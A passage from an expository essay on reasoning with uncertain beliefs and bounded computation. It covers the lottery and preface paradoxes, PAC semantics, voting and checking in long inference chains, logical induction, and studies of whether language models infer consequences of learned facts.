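Kyburg's own reply was to give up closure. A rational agent may have beliefs that cannot all be true, as long as it doesn't join them into one contradictory belief. The encyclopedia objects that paradoxes would then lose their power to change anyone's mind, since a paradox is a set of plausible claims that cannot all be true. It suggests that Kyburg could reply that inconsistency is easier to tolerate when it is spread over many beliefs. The bound on errors makes this precise. If *n* sentences cannot all be true, their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is false with probability at least 1/*n*. With a threshold of 0.99, a coherent agent therefore cannot believe every sentence in a set of 99 or fewer sentences that cannot all be true, and most philosophical paradoxes have only three or four.

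Others give up the threshold. People are reluctant to assert that a ticket in a million-ticket lottery will lose, but they will say so once a newscaster has read out the winning number, even though newscasters sometimes misread. Timothy Williamson explains this reluctance by arguing that we should assert only what we know, and that high probability isn't enough for knowledge. This may solve the lottery paradox but not the preface paradox, because the author has ordinary grounds for every claim. An agent could also have only credences and no beliefs. It would then have to keep track of how its uncertainties are related, and even ten sentences have 1,024 combinations of true and false. Plain beliefs save a limited agent much of this work.

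The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb keeps both closure and high probability by requiring beliefs to be stable. A set of worlds is stable if learning anything compatible with it would leave its probability above 1/2. With finitely many worlds, this means each world in the set is more probable than all the worlds outside the set combined. In the boldest version of the theory, the agent believes whatever is true in every world in the smallest stable set. For the agent with KEY, that set contains the first two cases, since 0.45 and 0.40 are both more than 0.15, so the agent believes r as well as the three sentences. In the lottery, each possible winner has probability 0.01, so no set that leaves out a ticket is stable, and the agent doesn't believe that any particular ticket will lose.

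Stability, however, depends on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. If the coat has four equally likely pockets and the agent starts to wonder which one the key is in, the second case splits into four, each with probability 0.10. Each is less probable than the 0.15 outside the set, so the agent no longer believes that the key is in the house. Stability also fails abruptly as the number of conclusions grows. If an author makes 68 independent claims, each with probability 0.99, the probability that all are true is 0.505, and the author may believe the whole book. A 69th claim lowers this probability below 1/2, and the author may no longer believe any particular claim.

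Of these replies, giving up closure seems to have the smallest drawbacks for an agent that reasons in long chains. The agent can still draw conclusions from several premises if it keeps a running total of their risks. A conclusion from *n* premises, each with a credence of at least 1 − ε, should have a credence of at least 1 − *n*ε.

### Rules that hold in most cases

The same sum applies to rules an agent has learned from examples. In 2000 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed PAC semantics, named after "probably approximately correct" learning. Under this semantics, a sentence is acceptable if it is true in at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases drawn from a fixed probability distribution. Belle and Juba, in *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic*, describe this standard as weaker than classical entailment but note that it assumes very little about the distribution.

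Suppose the sentences of KEY are rules about where someone's key is each morning, and each is true on 95 per cent of mornings. On any morning when r is false, at least one rule fails, so r is true on at least 85 per cent of mornings. *Efficient reasoning in PAC semantics*, a talk abstract from the Institute for Advanced Study, points out that a conclusion drawn from learned rules comes with the same kind of guarantee as the rules. The guarantee is only an average, so a rule that holds on 95 per cent of mornings may still fail on every morning when it snows.

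Adding error rates can greatly overstate how often a conclusion fails. Suppose an office has ten rules that all fail on public holidays, which make up 5 per cent of days, and hold on all other days. A conclusion that needs all ten is true on at least 95 per cent of days, but adding their error rates guarantees only 50 per cent. Juba (2013), in *Implicit Learning of Common Sense for Reasoning*, avoids this overestimate by never writing the rules down. For each observed case, the agent adds what it saw to its knowledge base and looks for a derivation of the conclusion. It accepts the conclusion if it finds a derivation in a large enough share of cases. An unstated rule can still support a derivation, because the observed facts make it true in the cases where it holds.

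By a standard statistical bound, about 600 independent cases are enough to be 95 per cent sure that the true share is no more than five percentage points below the observed one, however many rules the conclusion needs. But the agent has no rules to inspect or reuse. Juba (2019), in *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning*, shows how to adapt certain proof searches that work backwards from the conclusion so that they learn the rules they need along the way.

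### Voting on each step

A majority vote over repeated tries can make a single random answer more reliable, and it helps even more in a chain. If each of three independent tries is right with probability 0.9, the majority is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. If each try is right with probability 0.99, taking the majority of three at every step raises the probability that all 100 steps of an argument are right from 0.37 to 0.97.

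The agent should vote on each step rather than on the finished argument. A complete run is free of errors with probability only 0.37, so the probability that at least two of three runs are free of errors is 0.30, which is worse than a single run. Voting on final answers can still work if the mistaken runs all reach different answers, but the agent is then relying on its errors not to agree.

Voting doesn't correct errors that the tries share. Suppose an agent always gives the same wrong answer to one question in ten and always gets the other nine right. On a randomly chosen question, a single try is right with probability 0.9, and so is the majority of a thousand tries. All thousand tries agree on each mistake, so the agent is likely to become more confident in it. A false sentence in the knowledge base has the same effect, because every try starts from it.

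### Long chains in language models

Researchers can measure error growth directly in large language models, which produce text by repeatedly sampling the next word or part of a word. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how long such models can carry out a plan they are given. Each prompt contained a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

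If every step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a model completes *t* steps without error with probability *p*ᵗ. This probability falls to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. It reaches 0.5 after about 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step and after about 693 at 99.9 per cent, so a small gain in accuracy can allow a much longer chain.

The models did worse than this formula predicts from their accuracy on the first steps. Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models in this test, was almost perfect on the first turn when answering without written reasoning, but by turn 15 fewer than half its runs were still free of errors. The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, even though they were almost perfect at looking up single words or adding pairs of numbers when they did only one of the two.

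Sinha and colleagues suspected that seeing earlier mistakes made the models more likely to make new ones. To test this, they wrote the models' earlier answers themselves, made a chosen share of the totals wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models remained almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text alone did not explain their decline. Errors in these chains are therefore not independent, because one makes the next more likely. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

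Written reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words each model could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy:

| Model, with written reasoning | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond six steps. If GPT-5's steps failed independently, its result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps. These figures are for models from 2025 on one artificial task that required no planning.

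Two other fixes helped less. Asking models to recheck their totals helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows. Qwen3's reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. Majority voting barely improved on a single answer, though it used as much text as written reasoning would have.

Yet Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) found that voting was enough in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They used a separate call to a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, for every move. Each call received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move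 and the new positions.

The system sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong answer, it wins by a lead of *k* votes with probability

*p*ᵏ / [*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ].

With *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 3, the probability of choosing the right move is 0.9986, and the choice takes fewer than four votes on average. With *p* = 0.999, a lead of three gives a probability of about 0.999 that all the million-odd moves are right. A billion moves would need a lead of four for the same reliability, because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the actual run, the system made no errors.

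The two experiments' results probably differ because the attempts in each shared different information. Sinha and colleagues' models voted with their earlier answers in view, so one wrong total could cause errors in every later vote. Meyerson and colleagues gave each call only the information it needed for one move. They also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs of faulty reasoning. Before this filtering, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than they would have been if errors were independent. Some shared errors remained, since one move took 18 rounds of voting. Every prompt also included the strategy, so if it had been wrong, the votes would have agreed on the wrong moves.

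### Finding an answer and checking it

Unlike voting, checking can find the right answer even when it is not the most common one. Suppose an agent produces 100-step proofs that are correct 37 per cent of the time and can check them reliably. It needs fewer than three attempts on average to get a correct proof. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, it needs about a thousand attempts, but the proof it accepts is just as trustworthy.

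But the checker must be much more reliable than the search. Suppose it accepts every correct proof and one incorrect proof in a thousand. If one attempt in a thousand is correct, about half the proofs it accepts will be wrong.

A striking case is the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about polynomial maps, which turn one list of complex numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be undone, so no two points end up in the same place. In July 2026 mathematicians using the AI model Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao set it out on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point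 with these coordinates:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this by substituting the numbers, which Tao calls extremely quick. Finding the map was much harder. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them have to vanish, so Tao thought a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

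If the conjecture had been true, its proof might have been extremely long and harder to check than the counterexample. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions, but Tao notes that the two-dimensional case remains open.

A checked derivation shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true. In the Jacobian counterexample there is little doubt about the premises, because they are the rules of algebra and the definitions in the conjecture. In KEY, a proof assistant can confirm that r follows from the three sentences, but the agent's credence in r is still 0.85, because all of its doubt was about the premises. If the agent then searches the house and the key isn't there, it learns that exactly one of the three sentences is false. Its credence in each falls from 0.95 to 0.67, and it can't find out which one to give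 up by rechecking the proof.

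## Probabilities for what has not been proved

Ordinary probability theory can represent doubt about the three sentences of KEY, because each might be false, but not doubt about what a knowledge base entails. An agent with NUMBER is certain that n is 341 and of the rules of arithmetic, but may have no idea whether 341 is prime until it has finished dividing. A credence of 0.32, the share of odd three-digit numbers that are prime, seems sensible, but it violates the axioms of probability.

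Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate two kinds of doubt with a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because we did not see the coin toss that determined its input, and no amount of thinking will help. Or we may be unsure because the program works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, and we haven't done the calculation. This second kind of doubt, which we can remove by thinking alone, is called logical uncertainty.

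### Why coherence implies omniscience

A probability function P gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1 and meets two conditions. Every logical truth gets 1, and if A and B can't both be true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). An agent whose credences meet these conditions is coherent. It is certain of every logical truth by definition, and if A entails B, its credence in B is at least as high as its credence in A:

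1. Since A entails B, A and "not B" can't both be true, so P(A) + P(not B) = P(A or not B), which is at most 1.
2. "B or not B" is a logical truth, so P(B) + P(not B) = 1.
3. Therefore P(A) ≤ P(B).

Let A be the part of NUMBER that the proof uses, and let B be "n is composite". The agent's credence in A is 1, so its credence in B must also be 1 and its credence in "n is prime" must be 0, even before it has divided n by anything.

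The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent who breaks them will, like Carol, accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. An agent with credence 0.32 that 341 is prime would pay 32 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is, and that ticket is worthless in every possible world. But the seller can be sure of the profit only by knowing that 341 isn't prime, which the buyer doesn't know. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that only a logically omniscient agent would be safe from every such seller.

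Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls it absurd to treat ignorance of logic as irrational and ignorance of facts as merely unfortunate. Garber argues that not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no worse than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

### Credences that change through thinking

The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and he later wrote of "evolving" or "dynamic" probabilities, which change as an agent thinks, even if it observes nothing new. Suppose an agent tests whether 341 is prime by dividing it by 2, 3 and so on. After each division that leaves a remainder, it sets its credence that 341 is prime to the share of primes among the three-digit numbers that also leave a remainder in every division so far.

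| Divisors tried | Three-digit numbers that pass | Credence that 341 is prime |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 450 | 0.32 |
| 2, 3 | 300 | 0.48 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 240 | 0.60 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 206 | 0.69 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 341 fails | 0 |

Every credence in the table is reasonable given the work done so far, although the agent moves further from the truth until the last division. All the credences but the last are incoherent. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that, in general, making credences obey the axioms takes computation, so we can't expect estimates made in limited time to obey them.

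Good's idea allows these credences but doesn't require them. Garber discusses a more definite rule, under which an agent that learns that h entails e must set its credence in e given h to 1 and then restore coherence. Suppose its credence was 0.5 in h and 0.4 in "h and e". The two credences must now be equal, but the agent can lower the first to 0.4, raise the second to 0.5, or move both to 0.6. The rule therefore leaves open whether the discovery counts for h, counts against it, or does neither.

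Ian Hacking's 1967 paper "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" relaxes the axioms themselves. Under his proposal, an agent needs full credence only in what it explicitly knows, and must give B at least as much credence as A only if it explicitly knows that A implies B. An agent that has tried 2, 3, 5 and 7 may then keep its credence of 0.69 that 341 is prime. It may also have a credence of 0.01, since nothing it knows yet rules this out. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals specify what the agent should do once it has proved an implication, when the hard question is what credence to have before then.

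### Entailments as things to learn

Garber came to the subject through a problem that the philosopher Clark Glymour raised about scientific evidence. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Glymour pointed out that, by the standard theory of probability, this should not have made anyone more confident in general relativity. If the evidence e is already certain, then P(e) and P(e given the hypothesis h) are both 1, so Bayes' rule makes P(h given e) equal to P(h). Garber answers that Einstein did learn a new fact, that his theory entailed e. A logically omniscient agent would have known this as soon as it thought of the theory.

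To represent such discoveries, Garber describes the agent's opinions in a small language built for the problem. The language contains h, e and "h entails e", and the probability function treats each as a letter with no internal structure. Any assignment of true or false to the letters counts as a possible state of the world, so the agent can have any credence in "h entails e" and still be coherent.

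The agent must also have the same credence in "A, and A entails B" as in "A and B, and A entails B", a condition that gives "entails" some of its meaning. Garber proves that an agent can satisfy this condition and still have a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in every sentence of the form "A entails B", except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction.

Suppose a scientist is certain of e and has these credences:

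- 0.2 that h is true and entails e
- 0.1 that h is true and does not entail e
- 0.2 that h is false and entails e
- 0.5 that h is false and does not entail e

Her credence in h is 0.3. If she proves that h entails e, it rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. But if the first two numbers had been 0.05 and 0.25, and the other two unchanged, her credence in h would have fallen from 0.3 to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.2) = 0.2. Both sets of credences meet all of Garber's conditions, so he has shown that old evidence can support a new theory, but he has not shown when it should. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach of this type can solve the problem of old evidence, and that a classical Bayesian solution was available all along.

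Even if Howson is right about old evidence, Garber's method allows some logical uncertainty. For NUMBER, the agent can treat "341 is prime" as a letter and give it a credence of 0.32, much as Halpern and Pucella let an agent leave open an impossible world where 341 is prime. The method helps less with KEY. If p, q and r are letters and the agent is certain of the three sentences, it must be certain of r, because coherence still requires certainty about whatever follows from them by "and", "or", "not" and "if". The agent could treat "p or q" as a single letter, but it would then lose the connection with p and q that makes the proof by cases possible.

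Haim Gaifman's 2004 version requires coherence only relative to a limited set of sentences. An entailment constrains the agent's credences only if the agent can prove it without using any sentence outside the set. If the set contains "341 is prime" and the results of dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7, but nothing about 11, the agent may have a credence of 0.69 that 341 is prime. Once "11 × 31 = 341" and the step from there to "341 is composite" are added, that credence must be 0. This describes well how an agent's obligations grow as it considers more sentences. Like Hacking's proposal, though, it rules out some credences but provides no way to choose among the rest.

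### A market in sentences

Another way to repair the theory is to keep the Dutch book argument but restrict who may bet against the agent. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) models fair bets on unproved statements using traders with limited computational resources. Garrabrant and colleagues had built a full theory, called logical induction, on a similar restriction.

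Every sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. The agent's credence in φ on day n is the price Pₙ(φ) at which it must buy or sell shares in φ. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the agent writing its explicit credences in a spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a new column each day.

A deductive process produces a growing list of proved sentences. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every sentence provable from the usual axioms of arithmetic in at most n characters. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence on the list true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. A plausible world may still be impossible, since the proof that exposes the contradiction may be too long to have appeared yet.

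A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares based on the day and the prices so far. It is efficient if it can compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. We value its holdings in each plausible world by adding its cash to what its shares are worth in that world. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, are bounded below but not above, so that it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

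Suppose the price of "341 is composite" stays at 68 cents and a trader buys one share a day. After five days the trader has spent $3.40, and in the worst plausible world its shares are worthless. On day 6 the proof appears on the list. The trader's six shares are now worth $6 in every plausible world, so it is $1.92 ahead, and it gains another 32 cents every day from then on. It never risked more than $3.40, so this market is not a logical inductor.

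A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the list contains "p or q" from KEY, a share in p costs 20 cents, and a share in q costs 30 cents. One of each costs 50 cents, and at least one of them pays $1 in every plausible world. The trader can therefore count a profit of at least 50 cents without learning where the key is. If it can keep buying at these prices, it exploits the market.

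### Prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process, an algorithm can compute the prices of a logical inductor. The prices have to allow for the traders' orders, but the orders depend on the prices. This circular dependence is hardest to resolve for a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would make money at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each order to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

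For example, suppose one trader orders 0.32 − x shares of "341 is prime" when the price is x dollars, where a negative order is a sale. It trades nothing at 32 cents. A second trader has reasons to think 341 is composite and orders 3 × (0.08 − x) shares. Their orders add up to 0.56 − 4x, which is zero at a price of 14 cents. At that price, the first trader buys 0.18 of a share and the second sells the same amount, so the agent neither gains nor loses money whether or not 341 is prime.

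Each day the algorithm takes into account more traders from a list of all efficient traders. It combines their orders into one large trader's, giving less weight to traders further down the list and never letting any of them lose more than a fixed budget. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing in any world. If one efficient trader could exploit this market, the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of its unlimited profits, and the other traders' losses would be too small to cancel them. The combined trader would then also make unlimited profits, which the prices prevent.

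### Right before the proof arrives

The useful properties of logical inductors follow from the logical induction criterion alone. To prove that logical inductors have a property, Garrabrant and colleagues describe an efficient trader that would exploit any market without it.

The price of each sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, making at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40.

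In the limit, the prices are coherent. If the price of some theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, gaining about 10 cents on each. So the price of every theorem goes to $1, and for similar reasons the price of every refutable sentence goes to $0. If two sentences can't both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. The limiting price of a sentence that the axioms leave undecided is strictly between $0 and $1.

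An agent could get all theorems right in the limit with a much simpler method than logical induction, by starting with a credence of 0 in everything and changing it to 1 when a proof appears. With logical induction, the prices can also be right before the proof. Suppose φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on are theorems that are quick to write down, however hard they are to prove. Then Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth theorem on the nth day, goes to $1.

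Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no proof covers all inputs at once. For each n, we can prove the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by running the program, but the running time grows so quickly that the deductive process may be nowhere near finishing that run on day n. Suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n fell below 95 cents again and again. A trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents in profit and repeat. A logical inductor doesn't allow unlimited profit of this kind, so the price can fall that low only finitely often. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the later ones.

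The same theorem applies to sentences like "341 is prime", to which we gave a credence of 0.32. For each n, let φₙ be whichever of "n is prime" and "n is composite" is true. An efficient trader can find out which by trial division, because that takes at most n steps. So for large enough n, the inductor's price for φₙ on day n is close to $1, and a trader could exploit prices based only on how common primes are.

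If no efficient method can predict which sentences in a sequence are true, their prices approach the frequency of true ones. Let the nth sentence be "the decimal digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7." Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The sentence is short, but checking it takes far too long. Suppose that one digit in ten at these positions is a 7, and that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subset where 7s are more or less common. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. If the prices stayed near 15 cents, a trader could sell shares and pay out on only one in ten, for an average gain of 5 cents a share. It would space out its sales to limit how much it had at risk at once. Each sentence's price eventually moves to 0 or $1, after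 the deductive process has settled it.

Prices also come to reflect the logical relations between sentences, even before anyone has proved or disproved those sentences. If exactly one of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true for each input, the three prices for input n add up to nearly $1 on day n. If they repeatedly added up to $1.10, a trader could sell one of each, pay out $1 when the program finished and keep 10 cents.

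We can't always recognise good credences by checking how often the sentences are true. For example, sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the sentences in a block say that the same remote digit of π is even. If nobody can predict the digits, a credence of 0.5 in each sentence is right. But the latest block or two always contain most of the sentences so far, so the share of true ones can keep swinging between nearly all and nearly none. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices approach 50 cents here too, as long as the digits are hard to predict.

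### A guarantee without a deadline

All these theorems are about what happens eventually, and they give no bound on how long it takes. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one even if we set the price of every sentence, including 1 + 1 = 2, to 0 on day 23, because the traders can profit from the mistake only on that day. The same is true if we ruin the prices on any finite number of days. The criterion therefore allows any credence in "341 is prime" on a given day, and the prices on that day can be badly incoherent.

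Logical induction sets a standard for an endless series of credences, but it doesn't determine what credence an agent should have now. For an agent that has to decide now whether a particular number is prime, the random prime test is much more useful, because its error rate has a known upper bound after every round.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it must run all the traders it has taken into account, check their possible losses in the plausible worlds and search for suitable prices. The number of worlds to check can double with each sentence the traders bet on. The algorithm therefore does much more computing than the traders it protects the agent against, and it offers no protection against a bettor with greater resources. *ARCHES* adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a limited reasoner needs for a particular task. Garrabrant and colleagues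 call their account theoretically interesting but impractical. They point out that the algorithm does not select which sentences to work on, so an agent can't direct it to the one on which a decision depends.

In 1964 Gaifman asked that an agent's credence in a general claim approach 1 as it sees more instances hold. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can satisfy this demand and also be coherent in the limit. For the program that outputs only 0, 1 or 2, the probability a logical inductor gives each new instance approaches 1, but its probability for "every output is 0, 1 or 2" settles below 1, because the axioms don't prove the general claim.

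### Testing promises of reward

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer 2023) extends the approach from credences to choices. Its agent faces a series of decisions and considers hypotheses, each of which specifies an option to choose and predicts the reward. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose options yield the high rewards predicted.

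Suppose that every day the agent can take 8 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if some remote digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis is that the agent should take the ticket and will earn 10 cents on average. If the digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the agent's tests will support this estimate, and it should come to prefer the ticket. Another hypothesis is that the agent should take the ticket and will earn 50 cents on average. The agent keeps testing this hypothesis from time to time, but it can reject the estimate because the tickets pay only a fifth of that. The agent never has to compute the digit before it chooses.

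The theory also covers problems where logical omniscience leads to contradiction. Suppose the agent can take either 50 cents or a box that contains $1 if and only if the agent doesn't take it. An omniscient agent that wants as much money as possible would know what is in the box. If the box contained $1, the agent would take it, so the box would be empty. If the box were empty, the agent would take the 50 cents, so the box would contain $1. An agent that tests hypotheses avoids this contradiction. Whenever it takes the box, it finds nothing, so it learns to take the 50 cents.

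Oesterheld and colleagues point out that games often have this structure, because each player's environment contains others trying to predict what that player will do. They prove a folk theorem about the strategies that several of their agents can converge on when playing one another. Folk theorems typically show that many patterns of play can be stable, so knowing that all the players are rational in this sense may not be enough to predict what they will do. The requirement to test each hypothesis infinitely often also has no deadline, so an agent can meet it and still choose badly on any finite number of days.

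## Whether language models draw the consequences of what they have learned

We can list everything that an agent with KEY starts from, but we have no such list for a large language model. Training on text adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that store what it has learned. The model's knowledge base consists of the facts stored in its weights and the text of its prompt.

A language model's resource bound depends on whether it may write before it answers. The model produces each word or part of a word by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers (32 in the small model Llama 3 8B). If it must answer at once, it can draw only the consequences that a single pass allows. If it may first write out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, each word it writes becomes input to the next pass, and the bound is the amount of text it may write.

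Nobody can yet read a list of facts off a model's weights, so researchers have to ask the model questions, and the answers are ambiguous. A model may answer correctly because its training text stated the consequence outright. It may also have drawn a consequence without giving it as an answer. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Reversal Curse* that models learn to predict what people would write rather than what is true. Researchers can avoid the first problem by inventing a fact that no earlier training text contained. They train the model on it, check that the model can repeat it, and then ask for something that follows from it.

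A model that repeats the fact but misses the consequence may do so for any of three reasons, which predict different remedies:

- The model hasn't stored the fact in a form that later steps can use. Storing it differently should then help, even without extra computation.
- The computation is too short. More computation should then help, even if the fact stays stored as it was.
- Nothing prompts the model to draw the consequence. It should then succeed when someone asks the right question.

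### Learning that A is B

"Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" entails "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", and few inferences are shorter. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts of this kind, each in 30 wordings. When the training sentences gave the description before the name, the largest model supplied the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When the sentences gave the name first, the success rates were 50 per cent in the trained direction and zero in reverse. In that reverse direction, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set.

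They called this failure the reversal curse, and found signs of it in GPT-4's knowledge of real people too. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79 per cent of cases. When asked for the child of a parent it had named, it succeeded in only 33 per cent. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked who her son is.

A model readily concludes "B is A" when "A is B" is in its prompt, so the inference is short enough for one pass. The model is also asked for the consequence directly. It fails when the fact is only in its weights, which suggests that the cause is how training stores the fact.

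Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, later trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined the internals of models trained with related methods and found little sign of a single stored fact usable in both directions. The evidence fitted two separate entries, one for each direction. On that reading, such a model has stored the consequence as a second sentence instead of inferring it from the first.

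### Changing a fact and asking what follows

Researchers can also change a fact that a model already has. If they train it to say that someone is now a citizen of Japan, its answer to "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?" should change too. MQuAKE and RippleEdits, two sets of test questions from the early 2020s, check for such consequences. Edited models could often state the new fact but not answer questions that depended on it.

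Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, repeated the MQuAKE test on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After training on the new facts, the models could state them 97 to 100 per cent of the time, and they already knew 86 to 91 per cent of the facts needed for the second step. They would have answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly if they had combined the two facts whenever they knew both, but they answered only about 30 per cent correctly. Before that training, they correctly answered about half of the corresponding questions about their original facts. After either ordinary training or a more elaborate method, between a quarter and just over half of the wrong answers named the intermediate item, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state.

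To find out why, Shi ran the original model on "This is about Japan" and copied its internal state at the last word. Shi then inserted that state into a middle layer of the edited model, at the point where the question refers to the person's country. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28 per cent, depending on the editing method, to about 55 per cent. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent. The number of layers and the question were unchanged, so a shortage of layers and the question's wording can't explain most of the failure. Training had made the model produce the word "Japan" but had not put a representation of Japan where the second step of the inference uses one.

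Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, reached a similar diagnosis with facts that were new to the models. For example, they trained a model on the facts that the embryo expresses a certain protein and that a certain drug targets this protein, then asked which drug targets proteins expressed in the embryo. Six models recalled the single facts at least 97 per cent of the time but answered only 5 to 18 per cent of the combined questions. Moving a model's internal representation of the starting item from one layer to another multiplied its accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2. These gains are for the layers that worked best, which the model cannot find for itself, so they show that the information was present but not that the model could have used it unaided.

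The two studies found different remedies effective. Dai and colleagues trained the middle layers to resemble later ones and nearly doubled accuracy on combined questions for one family of models. When Shi tried this method on MQuAKE, it did worse than ordinary training on all three models. Shi got much better results by training the model to represent the person's country the way it represents Japan when reading about Japan. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71 per cent of questions correctly, more than the 54 per cent it had answered correctly with its original facts.

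Ordinary training also changed answers that the new fact gave no reason to change. Shi asked Qwen2.5-7B about other subjects of the same relation, such as other people's citizenship, using questions it had answered correctly before training. After training, it answered only 42 per cent of them correctly. By the standards used for inference procedures, this way of adding a fact is unsound as well as incomplete.

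### Training on the consequences themselves

In 2024 Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues proposed deductive closure training, named after the closure of a set of beliefs under a rule. A model writes out statements that its training documents imply or contradict, works out which are likely to be true together, and trains on those. It does this inference during training instead of when it is asked a question. Every knowledge base has infinitely many consequences, so the method can't produce real closure. Its value depends on whether training on some consequences also helps with the others.

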